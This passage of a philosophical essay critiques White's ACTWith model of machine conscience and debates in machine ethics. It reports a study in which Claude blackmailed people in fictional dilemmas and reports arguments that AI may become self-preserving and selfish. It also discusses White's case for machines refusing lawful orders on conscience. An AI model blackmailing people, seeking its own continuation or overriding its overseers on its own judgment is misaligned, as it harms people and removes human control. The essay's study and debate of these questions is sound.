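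White therefore has to treat feeling as a function. A machine would "feel" the stranger's cold if taking in his situation changed what it was motivated to do, as compassion changes a person. This fits the functionalism that Lassiter finds in White's work. Rodogno could object that such a machine has only registered that the stranger is cold and adjusted its plans, without understanding what is bad about it. I think this is the main disagreement between White and those who require consciousness, and calling the feeling "not a question" does not settle it.

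Even if Semler (2025) is entirely right, White's conclusion about rights does not follow. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler distinguishes moral agents, who are sources of moral action, from moral patients, who matter morally for their own sake, and takes no position on how the two are related. Semler argues that artificial agents without consciousness could be fully responsible for what they do, but would still be barred from some roles in the moral community because they lack consciousness. White wants his machine to be an equal member of that community. A machine that could not suffer might have a claim to pursue its own ends, but it would not need the many rights that protect people from pain and fear.

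### Has anyone built it?

Semler's January 2025 thesis concludes that the language models and reinforcement-learning systems of the time were not moral agents, because they lacked moral understanding and the mental states needed for intentional action. But none of these systems was an attempt to build White's model, so this conclusion does not count against it.

White does not appear to have built such a machine either. In the 2010 paper, White presents ACTWith as a minimum architecture and deliberately leaves open how to implement it. In the 2013 chapter, White admits that the claim that moral rules would emerge from the model is weighty, and says the only way to test it is to build the machine. The uses White has reported since then are in ethics courses.

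Anyone who tried to build a machine with a conscience on White's account would first have to work out how to calculate the tension between two situations, because White gives no equation for it. The 2013 chapter says that a realistic version needs two measures of this tension, one for the agent and one for the world. White thinks the measure for the world is easy enough to get in physical terms, from the laws of physics and chemistry, but more complex for the situations that people care about morally. The draft of *Autonomous Reboot* adds the coloured light but gives no method for calculating its colour.

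White comes closest to practice in his work with Jun Tani, whose laboratory's robots typically use neural networks to predict what they will sense next and adjust themselves when the prediction fails. Like conscience on White's account, this process is driven by a gap that the agent measures for itself. But a failed prediction is a mistake about how things are, while conscience involves a judgment about how they ought to be. A robot could correctly predict that a cat will die in a fire and so have no error to correct.

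## What does White think machine ethics is for, and who disagrees?

White thinks machine ethics should try to produce agents with a conscience and, in the process, teach people about their own. Much of the field aims more modestly for machines that reliably do what their makers consider right. In the draft of *Autonomous Reboot*, White objects that this goal has little to do with morality. He suggests that if engineers only want tools that never misbehave, they may as well call their subject the "Ethics of Hammers".

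### Against the obedient machine

White takes this goal from Tonkens's description of the field. He objects that a perfectly obedient robot serves whatever ends its owners have. A discipline gets part of its worth from the ends it brings about, and some of these robots are weapons. Kant wrote in favour of perpetual peace, so White doubts that people who help build machines that kill on command can claim Kant's support, or even call themselves ethicists.

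That argument counts against one use of obedient machines, not against obedience itself. A pump that gives a patient the right dose every time follows rules as strictly as a military robot does, and Kant would not have objected to it.

White's other objection is clearest in his comments on Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots. The governor blocks any planned use of force that would break the laws of war. White calls this a "moral governor" and finds the phrase oxymoronic, because an agent with a governor doesn't govern itself and so is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. Arkin hoped that robots would behave better than frightened or angry soldiers. Robots would also spare soldiers the trauma of killing, but White counts this against them. He takes the suffering of returning soldiers as evidence that they never fully gave up their conscience, and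 a state that fights with machines loses the check that conscience provides.

White has a point about the check, but he underrates the governor. His example of an atrocity is an attack on a wedding party followed by a second strike on the rescuers. A robot with a working governor would refuse that attack if it recognised the guests as civilians, and human crews have not always refused. But the robot could not refuse an order that the rules allow and conscience forbids. White says a truly moral machine would disobey a "sound order" to fire rather than champion injustice. "Sound" must mean lawful and properly given, since nobody should disobey a morally sound order.

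Thomas Powers, a philosopher, defended a more general approach that he called "limited behaviorism". On this view, a right act is equally right whether a person or a machine performs it, so ethicists can start without a complete theory of moral agency. They try the frameworks they have and correct them as problems arise, much as new parents learn by raising a child. White replies that good parents do more than improvise, especially when they planned the child, and engineers plan every robot. He adds that early technology may limit what later engineers can do, so small steps could lead to a kind of machine that nobody can make good.

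Powers was less anti-Kantian than this exchange suggests. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), he explored how a machine might use the formula of universal law, reasoning that computers handle rules well and programmers could formalise the procedure. White would say that applying Kant's test is not enough, because the machine must also apply it out of duty. But White may also have to proceed by trial and error, since he can test the ACTWith model only by building it, and the first attempt might well go wrong.

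### The case for constraint

In the 2013 chapter, White discusses why engineers prefer "top-down" designs, in which the programmer supplies the rules. Such rules can forbid some conduct outright and cover situations the machine has never encountered. They also seem to make moral mistakes impossible, and engineers can read them, whereas a trained neural network is a black box. White answers that rules conflict in any sufficiently complex environment, and that a machine that has only rules has no guidance when none of them applies. He also suggests that what looks like a mistake in the laboratory might be a conscientious objection in a moral context.

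That suggestion helps explain why people want machines to be constrained. If a hospital robot refuses to give an injection, the staff need to know whether it has noticed something wrong or has broken down, and the two could look the same from the outside. A rule-bound robot will sometimes produce a bad result by following its rules, but its makers can predict when many of those failures will happen. Predictability matters more in most jobs than the ability to refuse, unless engineers can read a machine's conscience as easily as White hopes.

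Other critics doubt that anyone should build AMAs at all. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), examined the reasons machine ethicists give and found none convincing. They argued that preventing harm, for instance, requires a safe machine, and that calling the machine moral adds nothing. A robot can work among vulnerable people without being given moral decisions to make. They also rejected the idea that we should build AMAs to understand morality better, which is one of White's main reasons for building them.

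Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2020) that there are strong reasons to keep developing AMAs responsibly, because machines are entering social situations that call for moral skills. This only partly helps White, because they define AMAs by features such as interactivity, adaptability and autonomy, and their idea of autonomy is much closer to the engineer's than to Kant's. A machine could have all the moral skills they want without being free to set its own ends.

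White does not compare his view with recent work on training language models, but some of that work bears on whether teaching reasons works better than teaching rules or examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone. Training on examples of good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas also worked, and it took far less data than training on scenarios that resembled the test. Training on the test-like scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The blackmail results support White's view that an agent needs more than a list of correct actions. They don't show that the model governs itself, because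 its developers chose the reasons and wanted it to behave more predictably.

### Moor, Allen, Wallach and Beavers

White uses Moor's four levels but rejects the third, the explicit ethical agent, as the field's target. He also rejects Moor's test for it, under which people could infer that a robot was competent in an area if it could justify its decisions as persuasively as good human decision-makers do. In the 2013 chapter, White asks where the robot's reasons would come from. He calls this a moral equivalent of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a computer's symbols get their meaning. He adds that we need an account of human moral agency before we can use it as a standard, since some people might turn out to belong on Moor's third level, or even the second.

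This objection would be strong against a test for full moral agency, but Moor was testing only for competence in a particular area. A hospital might reasonably want to know whether a robot makes good decisions about pain relief, even if no one knows whether the robot understands pain.

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had discussed a similar "Moral Turing Test" in 2000, which compares a machine's moral behaviour with a person's. White discusses the test briefly, in two footnotes, where he notes that it counts actions as well as words but thinks it shares the weaknesses of Turing's original. He spends several pages on how Allen and his co-authors treat moral theories. They called utilitarianism a "computational black hole", because the effects of an action spread indefinitely and a machine might never finish adding them up. White replies that John Stuart Mill had already answered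 this objection. People don't need to calculate every time, because humanity has had its whole history to learn how actions tend to turn out, and conscience judges whether the inherited rules still give good results.

Mill's answer works for people, who already have a conscience. For a machine, the lessons of human history would be one more set of rules from outside, which White objects to in other people's designs. He would let the machine revise them, but he has no method for calculating what its conscience would conclude, so the practical problem that worried Allen remains.

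White's view is closer to Wallach's. In the draft, White takes up Wallach's complaint that ethicists had studied separate moral faculties when a moral agent works as an "integrated being", whose many considerations merge into one feeling or conflict and prompt reflection. White proposes conscience as the integrating process. About a year earlier, he had been more critical, rejecting what he took to be Wallach's assumption that specialised subsystems would handle moral reasoning and judgment. The two positions are compatible, since Wallach could hold that many specialised mechanisms together produce an integrated judgment. But Wallach wanted a platform for testing theories of how people decide, and White's theory has not yet been tested in this way.

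White also shares Beavers's fear that mechanical explanations of morality will end in ethical nihilism. White warns that if nobody can state a moral theory explicit enough to implement, researchers may stop looking for one and eventually forget why it mattered, and the people in charge would then decide what counts as right. Beavers proposed rearranging traditional moral concepts until the engineering problems can be solved, and White does this with Kant's concepts. Even so, the abstract of the first 2022 article, on PhilArchive, presents Beavers and Wallach as posing challenges to answer.

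White's fear of mechanical explanations is a little odd, since he compares conscience to a spring whose tension an engineer could measure. His own account describes a mechanism that includes the agent's ideal, so his objection must be to mechanisms that leave it out.

### What moral machines would be for

Allen and his co-authors were willing to rule out moral failure in machines because they thought building an artificial moral agent had different goals from raising a child. White thinks the goals are much the same. Parents accept that their children may do wrong because there is no other way to raise an adult. But we could do without moral machines, so White needs to show that they are worth the same risk.

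In the 2013 chapter, White argues that trying to build artificial moral agents would teach us about ourselves. He quotes the computer scientist James Gips, who hoped that programming ethical systems would expose the assumptions in our theories and help us to behave better. Moor likewise thought the exercise would force people to be clearer about which theories are best. A programmer would soon discover whether a theory that sounds complete in a book leaves most decisions to the reader's judgment.

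White uses the same idea to answer Eric Dietrich, a philosopher who argued that we should build machines with only humanity's good qualities and then let them replace us. Dietrich suggested programming them with our best moral theories. White replies that the proposal is premature because nobody has yet stated those theories in a form a computer could use. He also compares Dietrich's goal to that of any mother or teacher who wants the next generation to do better. He suggests that if we learned enough from teaching machines to be moral, we might improve ourselves and become the superior replacements.

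This plan is better than Dietrich's, but White makes Dietrich's sound milder than it is. White says there is "nothing shocking" about replacing ourselves with beings much like us, only better, but parents who want their children to do better do not want humanity to end with them.

White's other aim is a more just world. Technology frees people from drudgery, and White thinks we can measure justice partly by how equally people share that freedom. He points out that managers have already used robots to cut jobs and raise profits. He worries even more about how robots might change the people around them. A worker who hates robots may still begin to imitate their efficiency and coldness. A care robot would feel no compulsion to fight for a patient whose treatment an insurer considered futile, and staff who trusted the robot might stop asking whether the insurer was right.

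A robot with a conscience would object on the patient's behalf, but an insurer that wanted to cut costs wouldn't buy one. Rules for insurers would protect patients better and could be in place much sooner.

The chapter's closing pages also fit badly with White's Kantian view of machines. White quotes Versenyi's view that we should treat robots in whatever way makes our dealings with them most beneficial to people, and concludes that we should build autonomous ones. Tonkens complained that people give only human purposes as reasons for building AMAs. White can answer that these machines would also be free to pursue their own ends, but then the right way to treat them cannot depend only on what benefits people.

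White has taken the educational aim furthest. In *Augmenting Morality through Ethics Education*, he uses whistleblowers as examples for engineering students because they act on conscience when their employers would prefer obedience. Diana Martin, Eddie Conlon and Brian Bowe had objected that such cases encourage unrealistic heroics and distract students from reforming the profession. White answers that a company can adopt good procedures and still hire people who are unlikely to complain, so students need to ask whether they would accept the consequences of speaking up.

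One of White's classes at Twente in 2019 compared ACTWith with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how fighter pilots make decisions. A pilot or drone goes through the loop quickly to gain an advantage over an enemy, whereas people using ACTWith are meant to slow down and let someone else's situation change their plans. The students used the comparison to discuss why drone operators suffer trauma at a distance and how human autonomy differs from a drone's.

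White has used the model in more than thirty courses, with thousands of students. Feedback has been positive, but White acknowledges that nobody has studied whether the teaching works. If it does, that weakens one of his reasons for building AMAs, since the students learned about conscience without an AMA.

### Self-preserving AI

White addressed the dangers of AI more directly in the editorial *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections* (White, Brandt and colleagues, 2023). Each author wrote separately, and White wrote only the opening part, much of which reports other people's warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, feared that self-aware systems would pursue values different from ours and end human civilisation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI can evolve much faster than people do, and that competition may teach it to preserve itself. White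 explains that such an AI would have a stake in the outcomes of its decisions, become selfish, and perhaps want a future without us. He finds the concern worth raising but doesn't say how likely he thinks it is.

White's own worries in the editorial are mostly about people. He doubts that a pause or regulation would guarantee that AI benefits humanity, and he expects companies to use AI to mislead the public. He also imagines people leaving so much to AI that they could no longer tell whether it was working for their good. In the 2025 article, he adds that regulation tends to come too late and cannot fix some problems.

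His co-authors are more hopeful about institutions. Dietrich Brandt proposes an international AI safety foundation modelled on those for aviation, and Larry Stapleton welcomes European regulation and is broadly optimistic. Jan Söffner sees alignment itself as a problem, because people will adapt to machines at least as much as machines adapt to people.

The warning about self-preservation is awkward for White because he bases autonomy on self-maintenance. According to the editorial, an AI becomes dangerous when it is "invested" in the outcomes of its decisions. Yet in the draft of *Autonomous Reboot*, White wants moral agents to be invested in the future, and in the 2025 article he says that conscientious people stay invested in the results of their actions. He could answer that the dangerous AI cares only about its own future, while a moral agent cares about a future it shares with others.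 But Hendrycks argued that competition favours selfish AIs, and the companies most likely to build an autonomous machine are competing with one another.
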